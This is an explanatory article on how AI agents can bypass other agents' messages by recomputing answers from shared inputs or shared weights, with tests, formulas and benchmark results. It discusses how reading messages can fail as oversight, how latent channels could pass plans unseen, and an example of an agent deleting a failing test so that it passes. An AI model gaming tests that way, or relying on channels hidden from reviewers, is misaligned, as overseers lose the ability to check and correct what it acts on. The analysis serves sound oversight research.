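# How shared inputs and shared weights let one AI agent bypass another's messages

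## How an agent can reach an answer without reading it in the message

When several AI agents share a job, one often does part of the work and sends the next a message about it. The next agent does not always need that message. If it can see the same material as the first agent, or runs on the same trained model, it may work out the first agent's conclusion for itself, which is called recomputation. When recomputation makes the message wholly or partly unnecessary for the final answer, it is called a bypass.

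Engineers want to know whether the messages they pay for improve the answers. People who oversee AI systems want to read the messages to learn what the agents are acting on.

### Agents, weights and context

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is an LLM with software around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists tools, communication protocols and memory among the parts of that software. Simon Willison's weblog quotes a shorter definition from the AI company Anthropic, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool might be a search engine, a file system or a program that places orders.

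What a model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. They hold whatever the model has learned, including facts, skills, habits and characteristic mistakes, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one task to the next. The context is the text the model is given or produces during one run, which includes its instructions, the question, any documents it has opened, the conversation so far and its own output up to that point. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes this as y ~ p_θ(y | x), which means that the answer y is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the weights θ and the context x. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, though on an easy question it mostly won't.

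Now suppose another agent, the sender, writes a message m to the receiver, the agent that produces the final answer or action y. The receiver draws y from p_θ(y | x, m), but this formula doesn't specify how much y depends on m. If θ and x are enough to produce the answer, m may contribute nothing.

The sender and receiver can easily have the same weights θ. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* defines the agents in a multi-agent system as instances of possibly the same base model, each with its own role prompt. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of Claude with its own context window, which takes a task and returns only the result. If the main agent and the subagent run on the same version of Claude, they have the same weights but different text in their context windows.

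How different that text is depends on the design. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent starts with a fresh context, without the parent's conversation, unless it is a fork. The parent can pass it content only through the prompt, so Anthropic advises putting file paths, error messages and decisions there. A subagent given a file path can then read whatever the parent read in that file. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent delegates to specialised subagents that explore different aspects of the question in parallel, so their reports can contain material the lead agent has never read.

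In many of the systems that researchers test, agents receive the original question along with other agents' messages. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such arrangements. In the first, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and each agent after the first gets the question and the previous agent's reasoning. In the second, agents for code, mathematics and science reason about the question separately, and a summariser gets the question and all of their responses. In either arrangement, the final agent could ignore the messages and work out an answer from the question alone.

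### Two ways to hand over work

The usual message is text. The sender writes out its reasoning or its conclusion, and the software adds those words to the receiver's context.

The other way is to pass along some of the sender's intermediate results, most often its KV cache. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, every layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, which is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V without the mask that hides later tokens. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay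 the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again.

A receiver can use a cache that it did not compute. LatentMAS, a system that Zou and colleagues built, places the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own at every layer, and the receiver attends to them much as if it had read the sender's material itself. Only the last agent writes text. Each earlier agent takes the final-layer state that would normally yield a token and feeds it back in as the next input, for a set number of steps.

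Such a cache contains the sender's reading of the question as well as its reasoning and conclusions. For a similar chain of agents, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) writes an agent's memory as M_i = M_(i−1) ⊕ M_(i,prefill) ⊕ M_(i,reasoning), where ⊕ means joining end to end. The first part comes from the earlier agents, the second from reading the agent's own input, and the third from its reasoning. A receiver that gets all three parts could in principle use the sender's reading of the question and redo the reasoning.

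Copies of one model can exchange caches directly, as Chen and colleagues note, while different models generally need a learned translation between their internal representations. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a method called RelayCaching, based on the observation that the cache one copy builds while writing a text is highly consistent with the cache a second copy would compute by reading it. The method therefore reuses most of the first cache and recomputes only the parts where the two differ.

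### Why some researchers want readable messages

People can't read a KV cache as they can text, and part of the current thinking about AI safety relies on text being readable. Models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and a person or another program can check this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Lanham proposed this kind of oversight as a research direction in August 2022 and called it externalized reasoning oversight.

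The same hope extends to the messages between agents. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, observes that current AI systems store memories and communicate with other systems in text, and that this supports oversight. It warns that future systems may keep their memories in less interpretable formats. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a forum post about LatentMAS, says that an agent that has to put its thoughts into words can pass on a harmful plan only by disguising it. The post raises the concern that if agents pass internal states instead, such a plan could travel from agent to agent unseen. It offers no experiment and admits that nobody has studied how such hidden thoughts behave over long periods.

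Readable messages help people oversee agents if the receiver acts on what the sender wrote. A person who reads the message then knows what the receiver is acting on, and can correct or stop it before anything happens.

This assumes that the receiver gets the information from the message. That can be false even if the message is the only thing that passes from sender to receiver, because the receiver may be able to produce the same information itself from inputs or weights it shares with the sender. Inspecting the message would not show whether it had done so.

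A version of the problem exists inside a single model. Karthik, Liza and colleagues, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, want the written steps to support real reasoning rather than serve as "optional narration". Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* that nothing prevents a model from bypassing its chain of thought entirely as long as it has access to the original question when it produces its answer. The same argument applies when the written reasoning is sent as a message to a second copy of the model, which gives the answer and also has access to the question.

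### Ordering the buses

In an invented example, a school needs to hire buses for a trip with 310 pupils and 50 adults, and each bus seats 45. The sender writes out its working, which is that 310 + 50 = 360 and 360 ÷ 45 = 8, so the school needs eight buses. It passes this to the receiver, which has to place the order. The receiver, a copy of the same model that also has the problem in its context, orders eight buses.

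The receiver may have taken the eight from the message, but it didn't need to. Without the message, it still has the three numbers and can add and divide, so it still orders eight buses. If the eight in the message is changed to a nine, the receiver may trust the message and order nine, or it may do the calculation and order eight. With the original message, the order is the same whether the receiver copied the figure, worked it out, or copied it and then checked it.

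If the receiver is instead a different model from another company, with the problem still in its context, the sender and receiver no longer share weights. The receiver still orders eight buses with or without the message, because any competent model can do this arithmetic. Shared inputs are enough here if the receiver can use them. A model too weak to do the arithmetic would need the message even though it could see the problem.

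Shared weights mainly make two agents likely to approach a problem in the same way and make the same mistakes. If the sender's model tends to overlook the adults, it divides 310 by 45 and rounds up to seven buses. A copy that sees the same problem is liable to make the same mistake, and may order seven buses even after somebody has corrected the message to eight. A different model can work out the answer just as well, and it can also make mistakes, but there is less reason to expect it to make the same one.

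The second variation uses the copy again, but removes the problem from its context. The copy has only the instruction to order buses for a school trip and whatever the sender tells it. Its context no longer includes the fact that 310 pupils are going. Unless it guesses correctly, it must get the right number of buses from the message, either directly or by calculating it from figures the sender provides.

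Shared weights matter even when the receiver needs the message for its figures. If the message gives the three figures but leaves out the working, the copy does the reasoning itself, probably by the same steps as the sender. The copy may also make the same assumptions. If the problem never said how many people fit on a bus and the sender assumed 50, a copy that needs the number will tend to assume 50 too, because it learned about buses from the same training. Deleting the assumption from the message would not remove it from the receiver.

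So two agents can share inputs without sharing weights, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction. They call a receiver context-aware if it sees the sender's input and context-unaware if it does not. In between is the partial-aware case, where each agent holds evidence that the other lacks. They point out that a pair of agents can be in any of these positions whether or not both run on the same model.

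### What a person at the checkpoint controls

Suppose one programming agent sends another a message that suggests getting a failing test to pass by deleting it. A human reviewer removes the suggestion and forwards the rest. The receiver may well have the same idea anyway, because it is a copy of the sender and is working with the same code and failing test. If it acts on the idea, the log will show a deleted test after a message that didn't suggest deleting it. Blocking the whole message would not reliably prevent this either.

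Reviewers are less likely to notice that an agent has bypassed a message when they only read the message than when they edit it. A message can describe the sender's reasoning completely and accurately without describing the receiver's. Approving the message therefore doesn't amount to approving the receiver's reasoning, because the receiver may have reached its answer in a different way.

Writing messages in plain English does not stop a receiver from bypassing them. A receiver can also depend heavily on a KV cache that nobody can read. Keeping messages in text lets people inspect them, but the inspection covers what the receiver acts on only to the extent that the receiver depends on the message.

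A bypass can be useful, because a receiver that does its own work can reject a bad message, and designers often want that. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, have the receiver answer a question first, then show it another agent's message while it still has the question, its own reasoning and its own answer. They want to know whether messages can correct a wrong answer without making the receiver abandon a right one. This requires a receiver with some independence, but a reviewer who relies on the messages wants one that depends on them, and no design fully satisfies both needs.

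*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) lists several things besides the sender's information that can improve results when agents communicate, including extra computation, reused context and redundant reasoning. For example, two agents may outscore one simply because the second makes another attempt at the question.

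## What it means for a receiver to depend on a message

A higher score is weak evidence that the receiver used the sender's message. Researchers encountered this problem years before they built agents from LLMs.

### Signalling without listening

In the 2010s, several groups trained small neural networks to play games together and gave them a channel for sending each other symbols that initially had no meaning. The researchers hoped the networks would develop a code because doing so would raise their scores, and called this emergent communication. They usually showed as evidence that scores rose once the networks had the channel, and often gave examples of which symbol a network sent in which situation.

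*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening, which evidence of communication can conflate. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's messages change how it behaves. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

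Lowe and colleagues used a simple two-player game in their experiment. Each round had a new table of random payoffs, which both players could see. The players sent each other a symbol and then acted at the same time. After training, a player's symbol predicted its own next action. The researchers measured this with mutual information, I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) log [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))], which is zero if the symbol m and the action a are independent and rises as one becomes a better predictor of the other. In games with two actions, the mutual information was 0.202, and the players seemed to be announcing their moves.

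They then trained players while replacing every symbol with a random one before the other player received it, so the symbols could not help either player. The mutual information was 0.198, almost the same as before. The correlation arose because a single network produced both the action and the symbol, so the processing that sorted situations by best action also affected the symbol. With separate networks for actions and symbols, the mutual information dropped to 0.028.

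Even when the symbols did arrive, changing one had almost no effect on the other player's action in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. Lowe and colleagues also trained another network to predict what a player would do. It did about as well without that player's symbol as with it, because it could use the payoffs, which were shared inputs that made the messages redundant.

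Detecting listening requires changing the message and watching the listener. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a formula. For a listener in situation s that receives message m, the influence of the message is

D_KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ Σ p(a | m′, s) p(m′ | s) ], summed over the possible messages m′.

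The left-hand distribution gives the listener's probability of taking each action a, given the real message. The right-hand distribution averages the listener's action probabilities over the messages it might have received. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero if the listener would act the same way whatever message it received.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents during training for sending influential messages, and these agents did better at two games that require cooperation. Their influence came in bursts, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. A listener can therefore ignore nearly all messages and still depend on a few. Averaging over a whole game would largely hide that dependence.

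They also argued that influential messages must be useful, since the listener learned only from the game's own rewards and could ignore unhelpful ones. That reasoning doesn't apply to LLMs, which already tend to follow text in their context, including text that is wrong.

### Four claims about one message

Zhang and Emu adapted these ideas to LLM agents. The receiver has either the message that the sender wrote for the current example, a message the sender wrote for a different example, or no message. P_right, P_other and P_none are the receiver's output probabilities in these three cases, and A_right, A_other and A_none are the shares of answers it gets right. D is a distance between distributions, averaged over the examples. Zhang and Emu use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for D, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

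| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Encoding: the message carries information about some fact X about the sender | I(M; X) > 0 |
| Presence effect: having the message changes the receiver's output | D(P_right, P_none) > 0 |
| Content effect: having this message instead of another example's changes the output | D(P_right, P_other) > 0 |
| Content gain: having this message instead of another example's improves the answers | A_right − A_other > 0 |

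Whether a message encodes something depends only on the message. A sender that writes "eight buses" has encoded its answer, even if the receiver never uses the message. Zhang and Emu test whether the message encodes something less obvious, namely that the sender's answer is correct.

A presence effect can occur without a content effect. For instance, the receiver might set out its working more fully after any message, and just as fully after one about another school's trip. A content effect can make answers worse, as when the sender writes "nine" and the receiver orders nine buses instead of the eight it would have ordered without the message.

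A receiver can also show a large content gain with no presence effect. Suppose it orders eight buses with no message and eight with the right message, but orders twelve when it gets a message about a bigger school. Swapping the message makes the order wrong, so the receiver clearly reads its messages, even though it would have ordered correctly without one.

The distance between outputs also does not predict the gain in accuracy. Zhang and Emu measured this distance at the first token of the receiver's output. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, messages raised accuracy even in runs where the distance was small. On easier arithmetic and science questions, some runs had a large distance and no overall gain.

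### Removing the message and replacing it

In the removal test, the tester runs the receiver twice on each example with the same prompt, weights and settings, once with the message the sender wrote for it and once without. The difference A_right − A_none is the total effect of the message on accuracy, and the distance between the two sets of outputs is the presence effect.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, ran this test on text messages with five receivers and five benchmarks. The receivers had their own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's layout, and got either another agent's answer or a neutral placeholder. When they had that evidence, the average value of a message was close to zero. The receivers did use the messages, which corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones, but these effects nearly cancelled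 out. Of 2,667 questions that the receivers could answer correctly alone, they got 297 wrong with the message. Gong and colleagues checked 82 such cases, and in 77 of them the receiver had given the sender's wrong answer.

A removal test should therefore measure both the difference in accuracy and the number of answers that change in each direction. Lowe and colleagues pointed out another weakness of the test. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a network trained with messages may fail without them even if they contained nothing useful. For agents that learn from scratch, they recommend training one set with the channel and another without it, which is hard to do with a large pretrained model.

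The replacement test avoids the problem by always supplying a message. The tester collects the sender's messages for a set of examples, shuffles them so that none stays with its own example, and runs the receiver on the mismatched pairs. The difference A_right − A_other is the content gain. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) explains that the matched and mismatched runs use the same messages and differ only in the pairing. A malformed or unusual message cannot account for the difference, because it appears in both runs.

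The test result depends heavily on which other example supplies the replacement message. If both examples have the same answer, the replacement may contain the right answer, and the test will understate the content gain. Zhang and Emu choose replacements of about the same length and average the results of four for each example. *LatBridge* (2026), which tests messages made of hidden states, takes replacements from the same branch of mathematics or the same type of task. It also varies how much of the message is replaced, from a tenth to all of it, to see how the receiver's results change. These choices affect what counts as "content". A message about another algebra problem might prompt the receiver to use a method that works on this one, and the test would not count that help as a content gain.

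Gong and colleagues made a subtler replacement, reversing each message's conclusion but keeping its layout and citations. In all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark they tried, reversing a correct conclusion lowered accuracy and reversing a wrong one raised it. The receivers were following the messages' conclusions, even though they had evidence against them.

The two tests can give very different numbers for the same system. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026), two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and they communicated in vectors instead of words. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message, 80.8% with the right message, and 46.8% with a message from a question with a different answer. Accuracy therefore fell by 8.2 points in the removal test and 34.0 points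 in the replacement test. Most of the 34.0-point drop comes from the wrong message misleading the receiver, which doesn't happen when the system works as designed.

### Splitting the total effect

A short piece of algebra connects the two tests. Start with the total effect, then add and subtract A_other:

A_right − A_none = (A_other − A_none) + (A_right − A_other)

In words, the total effect equals the effect of a message from another example plus the effect of the right content.

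Suppose a receiver attempts 200 word problems. It solves 120 with no message (60%), 130 with a message about some other problem (65%) and 144 with the right message (72%). The right message raises accuracy by 12 points, but a message about another problem raises it by 5, so 7 of the 12 points require the right message. Someone who ran only the removal test might credit all 12 points to what the sender had worked out about the problem.

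The split varies considerably across real results. The table gives each part in percentage points. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and 4B and 8B are versions of the Qwen3 model with about 4 and 8 billion weights.

| Test | Total effect | Another example's message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Gazzaev and colleagues | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 |
| GSM8K, 4B, Zhang and Emu | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
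| GSM8K, 8B, Zhang and Emu | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B, Zhang and Emu | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B, Zhang and Emu | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the total effect of adding messages to the 4B model is close to zero because it combines two effects that are several times larger and nearly cancel. On MATH-500 the totals are large, but a message about another problem would have produced more than half of each. The samples are small, with 40 to 100 problems per row for Zhang and Emu, and the 8B model's content gain on MATH-500 could easily be zero.

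The identity is only arithmetic, so it is always true. Cheng and colleagues stress that it doesn't assume the receiver contains two separate mechanisms whose effects add up. In the science questions, a wrong message misleads the receiver and lowers A_other, which pushes one part down and the other up by the same amount. The −25.8 points therefore don't mean that the right message does the same harm and then outweighs it. The sum also can't show which part of the right message's benefit is generic. The parts can be lopsided in the other direction too. On one set of medical questions, Cheng and colleagues found that blanking the message lowered the score by 14.7 points and swapping it lowered the score by 0.4.

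### When a receiver can skip the message

Waiting for a message takes time, so it is useful for engineers to know when a receiver can do without it. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways, or "paths", of answering the same questions. On the first, the receiver answers alone. On the text path, the sender writes background knowledge for the question but does not answer it, and the receiver reads this before answering. On the cache path, a trained component translates the sender's KV cache into a form that the receiver can use. The main experiments paired models from two generations of the Qwen family at three sizes. The two models in each pair had different weights but were given the same question.

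They first examined a common argument for keeping several paths, which relies on an oracle, an imaginary selector that knows the correct answers. For each question, it picks a path that gets the answer right, if there is one. On the science benchmark OpenBookQA, the largest receiver answered 617 of 742 questions correctly alone, 645 with text and 598 with the cache. An oracle choosing among the three would have answered 670 correctly, 53 more than the receiver alone. This gain does not by itself show that the messages supplied knowledge for those 53 questions.

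But any change in the answers can raise an oracle's score, because the oracle keeps the good changes and discards the bad ones. A student who guesses on a four-option test gets 25% on average. If the student guesses twice and an oracle picks the better guess each time, the score rises to about 44%, even though the student has learned nothing. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) similarly reports that, for sets of lightly trained models, random variation reproduced much of the apparent advantage of choosing among them.

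Li and colleagues therefore gave the receiver two inputs that contain nothing specific to the right answer: the same question with its options shifted by one position, and the question with a message written for a different question. These inputs sometimes changed more answers than the real messages did, so the researchers resampled the results to match the number of changes. On OpenBookQA, an oracle with these controls gained about 40 questions, while the oracle with real messages gained 53. The controls thus produced 76% of the real gain, which was also the median across the seven combinations of model pair and benchmark. When the researchers also matched the number of changes separately for questions the receiver had got right and questions it had got wrong, the median was 85%.

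This undermines the oracle's gain as evidence that messages carry useful content. But it does not mean that 76% of a message's benefit is unrelated to content, because the controls and the real messages changed answers on different questions, and no working system has an oracle. Li and colleagues call the ratios descriptive for this reason. Text also gained more than its matched control in all seven combinations. The advantage was clear in five of them, but in only two under the stricter matching. The cache never clearly beat its control with the medium and large pairs.

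One of the controls is a replacement test, so its counts can go into the identity. On OpenBookQA, the largest receiver got 617 questions right alone, 624 with another question's text and 645 with the right text. Of the total gain of 28 questions, 7 came with another question's text and the other 21 came only with the right text, which is decent evidence that the right text helped through its content. With the smallest pair on ARC-Challenge, another science benchmark, the counts were 110, 130 and 126, so the right message added 16 correct answers, fewer than the 20 added by a message about something else.

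Under the skipping rule, the receiver first reads the question alone and assigns a probability to each option. Its uncertainty is one minus the highest probability. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the receiver answers without waiting for the message. Otherwise it gets the message as usual.

To set the threshold, Li and colleagues tested each of 20 candidates on a fresh set of questions. For the questions where a candidate would skip the message, they counted how often the receiver's answer without the message differed from its answer with it. A candidate passed if a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the true rate of changed answers was 5% or more. A candidate that bad had at most a 0.1% chance of passing. The system used the passing candidate that skipped the most messages, and always sent the message if none passed. Even if no answers changed, a candidate had to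 skip the message on at least 135 questions to pass.

The 5% tolerance applies to changed answers, whether right or wrong. The procedure is a removal test run only on questions where the receiver is confident, and it needs no answer key. It can approve skipping a harmful message, and every cache path it approved was less accurate than the receiver alone.

A threshold passed in 8 of the 18 main settings. The largest pair could skip messages on every benchmark, but the smallest pair could not skip them on any, because messages changed about half of its answers on the two science benchmarks and its confidence poorly predicted which ones.

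In four settings where text improved accuracy, the receivers skipped 59 to 80% of the messages on new questions and kept an estimated 76 to 95% of the gain. For example, a Llama receiver on ARC-Challenge skipped 68% of its messages and kept 3.24 of the 3.41 points that text added. In another of the four settings, the sender's context included the science fact behind each question and the receiver's did not. Yet the receiver gave the same answer with or without the message on 90% of the questions used to develop the system.

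These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions and receivers with at most 8 billion weights, and none of the systems used tools or several rounds of messages. The rule failed on GSM8K, where the receiver's confidence hardly predicted which answers a message would change. On the questions the rule covers, a receiver usually doesn't need the message. A bypass would produce this result, but the rule doesn't show how the receiver reaches its answer when it has the message.

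The 21 extra questions on OpenBookQA are harder to interpret. The right text helped more than the wrong text, so its content mattered. But the sender wrote it from the question and from what it had learned in training, and the receiver had the same question and training of its own. The receiver may have known the same facts but not written them down before answering. In both tests it gets the sender's notes, irrelevant notes or nothing, so it never writes its own. A fairer test would compare the sender's message with a self-generated message, which the receiver writes for itself using the same amount of computation. This would show whether the receiver could have produced the useful content itself.

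## Recomputing from shared inputs

In the OpenBookQA test, the sender and the receiver had the same question, so the receiver could also have drawn from it anything the sender did. A two-line proof from information theory shows that a message derived only from the question carries no information for an ideal reader who already has the question, even if the message is a worked solution to a hard problem. A real receiver has limited time and skill, so a worked solution can still tell it something it would not have found by itself.

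### When a message adds no information

Let X be the agents' shared input, M the message and T the correct answer. The conditional mutual information I(T; M | X) measures how much M would help an ideal reader predict T if that reader had already drawn every possible conclusion from X.

Suppose the sender writes M from X alone. It may choose its words partly at random, but the chance of each message depends only on X, so p(m | x, t) = p(m | x). Then:

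p(t, m | x) = p(t | x) · p(m | x, t) = p(t | x) · p(m | x)

I(T; M | X) = E[ log ( p(T, M | X) / (p(T | X) · p(M | X)) ) ] = E[ log 1 ] = 0

The first line shows that the answer and the message are independent once X is fixed. The second line substitutes this into the definition of conditional mutual information, where E is the average over examples. The top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the logarithm is always zero.

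In the bus example, X determines the message, because only one order is right. The message "eight buses" therefore carries zero bits by this measure, as would the solution to a problem that took a mathematician a year to solve.

The proof assumes that X is the sender's only evidence about T. This assumption fails if the sender searches the web, opens a file that no other agent has opened, or runs a program and reads its output. If Z is this extra material and the sender writes M from X and Z, then I(T; M | X) ≤ I(T; Z | X), so the message can add no more to X's information about T than Z does. Tests with private facts work by giving the sender a Z that provides information about T that X lacks.

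The receiver must also have all of X. It doesn't if it has only a summary of the conversation, or if its software has dropped the early pages of a long document. The sender's weights may also hold facts that the question leaves out, such as who painted a picture. A copy of the sender has the same knowledge, so the argument still holds if the weights count as part of X. If the sender is a different model, its weights belong in Z, because they may hold facts that the receiver lacks.

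### What a limited receiver can use

Suppose the question asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,633, which is 89. The number determines the answer, so a message giving the answer carries zero bits given the question. But a receiver that has to reply at once, without writing anything down, may well get it wrong without the message. With the message, it can copy 89 or check with one multiplication that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The proof assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computation, which no language model has.

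Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a limited one. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all those that a network of a certain size could implement, and ask how well the best member of the family can do. For a receiver that has X throughout, the usable information in M about T is

I_V(M → T | X) = H_V(T | X) − H_V(T | X, M).

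Here H_V(T | X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f(T | X) that any predictor f in V can reach. The formula gives the ordinary conditional mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but with a smaller V it can be positive even when the conditional mutual information is zero. For example, if the best predictor in V gives the right factor a probability of 1/4 without the message and 0.9 with it, the loss falls from 2 bits to about 0.15, so the message contains about 1.85 bits of usable information.

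Processing data can add usable information about the answer, even though it can never add ordinary information. For example, the sender can factor a number that the receiver can't, and the receiver can then copy the result.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, also allow for the burden that a message puts on its reader, which they call the protocol tax. Let R(0) and R(1) be the receiver's actual average loss without and with the message. Let R*(0) and R*(1) be the lowest losses that any receiver with the same limits could achieve. Then:

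gain = R*(0) − R*(1)

tax = [R(1) − R*(1)] − [R(0) − R*(0)]

value of the message = R(0) − R(1) = gain − tax

Suppose the best receiver of its kind would err on 20% of tasks without the message and 12% with it, a gain of 8 points. The actual receiver errs on 25% without it and 27% with it, so it does 2 points worse with the message even though the message contains useful information. Its gap from the best receiver grows from 5 points to 15, which makes the tax 10 points.

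Xie and colleagues assume that a receiver of the given kind could always ignore the message. The gain therefore can't be negative, and any harm has to appear in the tax. They also show, for logarithmic loss, what the gain consists of:

gain = I(T; M | X) + Γ(X) − Γ(X, M)

Γ, the slack, is how far the best limited receiver falls short of an ideal reader with the same material. If the sender has only X, the first term is zero by the proof above, so any gain comes from reducing the slack. The message then makes the answer easier for the limited receiver to reach, but no more certain for the ideal reader.

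Rewriting can also make an answer harder to reach. Xie and colleagues construct a case where a sender preserves all the relevant information but leaves the receiver almost no better than chance. In a small version, a receiver has to decide whether a number from 0 to 7 is at least 4, and it can only compare what it gets with a cut-off. This is trivial if it gets the number itself. But suppose the sender first relabels the numbers so that the four low ones become 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the four high ones become 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each label still identifies its number exactly, but the receiver gets at least three of the eight wrong whichever cut-off it uses. As the range of numbers grows, the error rate approaches one half.

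They found a milder form of this in real receivers. When they renamed the fields and action words in messages but kept the recommended step the same, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and by 6.0 points on ContextBench, where an agent must find the right parts of a codebase. Accuracy didn't change on BFCL, a test of calling functions.

### One protocol, opposite results

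In the main experiments by Xie and colleagues, a sender with 80 billion weights wrote messages of up to 128 tokens to a receiver with 9 billion. The receiver's next step counted as correct if it named both the right item, such as a file or a tool, and the right kind of action. On ContextBench, messages raised accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775. On ToolSandbox, where an agent uses tools for tasks such as looking up the weather, messages lowered accuracy from 0.889 (64 of 72 steps) to 0.653 (47 of 72).

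The sender in ContextBench saw more than the receiver did, so the gain there does not show that messages help when the inputs are shared. A third condition tests this more directly. The researchers replaced the message with everything the sender had seen, and the receiver's accuracy fell to 0.294. The receiver did far better with the message, even though the sender had written it from that same material and it could not contain more information. The pattern held on 100 steps where the total input was at most 8,192 tokens in every condition (0.280 with the material, 0.790 with the message), so texts too long for the receiver's context window don't explain it. This is good evidence that a sender can help by selecting and digesting text that the receiver could have read itself.

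The loss on ToolSandbox seems to come more from this pair of models and this message format than from the tasks. When a copy of the 9-billion-weight receiver served as the sender, accuracy rose slightly, to 0.917. Accuracy for gpt-4o-mini rose from 0.803 to 1.000 when it received messages from a stronger OpenAI model. On one set of ToolSandbox steps, a receiver scored 0.750 when the message was a structured record and 0.556 when it was ordinary prose.

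The same messages can be much more useful to some receivers than to others. Xie and colleagues replayed one set of ContextBench messages to eight models. The best got 73% of steps right, and MiniMax-M2.5 got under 4%. MiniMax named the right file 61% of the time but almost never the expected action. In a similar replay with another sender, models that failed in this way chose to read a file when the expected action was to edit it. Reading a file before editing it is reasonable, so some of the gap may reflect the scoring.

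Xie and colleagues also compared strong senders with weaker ones across 41 settings. A stronger sender tended to help if the receiver alone was right on less than about 63% of steps, and to hurt if it was right more often. This is consistent with the gain and the tax, since a receiver that already does well from its own view has little to gain from a better message but may still do worse after reading it. One exception was τ-bench, where the receiver alone scored only 14% and the stronger sender still didn't help.

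### Four cells

A tester has to vary both the message and the shared input to separate what the message adds from what the receiver could do without it. In an invented test, the sender solves 100 bus problems and writes a message about each. The receiver then places each order four times, given both the problem and the message, only the problem, only the message, or neither. The table gives the number of correct orders.

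| | Message hidden | Message shown | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver sees the problem | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| Problem withheld | 8 | 91 | +83 |

The messages are the same in both rows. Judging by a removal test on the top row, the school could do without the sender. In the bottom row, the receiver gets only eight orders right without the sender, and it gets those by guessing. A message's value depends on what else the receiver has, as well as on the message itself.

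The difference between the two values, 83 − 2 = 81, is the interaction between the problem and the message. A large positive interaction means that the problem can substitute for the message. The table doesn't show that the receiver in the top row ignores the messages and does its own arithmetic, because all 96 correct orders in the top-right cell could be copies of the sender's figure.

The calculation also gives the same result down the columns as across the rows. The problem adds 86 orders without the message and 5 with it, and 86 − 5 is again 81. The same number could therefore mean that the problem makes the message redundant for the receiver, or that the message makes the problem redundant. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to make the message and the problem disagree.

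### Messages and evidence as substitutes

Gong and colleagues filled in a table like this for five receivers and five benchmarks. The receivers were models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. BIRD tests writing database queries, with a description of the database as the evidence. DROP tests reading comprehension. The questions in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several passages. The researchers made sure the evidence was good enough to answer from.

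The interaction was positive in all 25 combinations, ranging from 16.9 to 69.2 points. These are the average scores out of 100 when gpt-4o-mini was both the sender and the receiver, so the two agents had the same weights.

| Benchmark | No evidence, no message | Message only | Evidence only | Evidence and message | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 | +25.3 |
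| MuSiQue | 14.6 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 53.9 | +30.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 74.1 | +24.8 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 | +40.0 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 | +48.6 |

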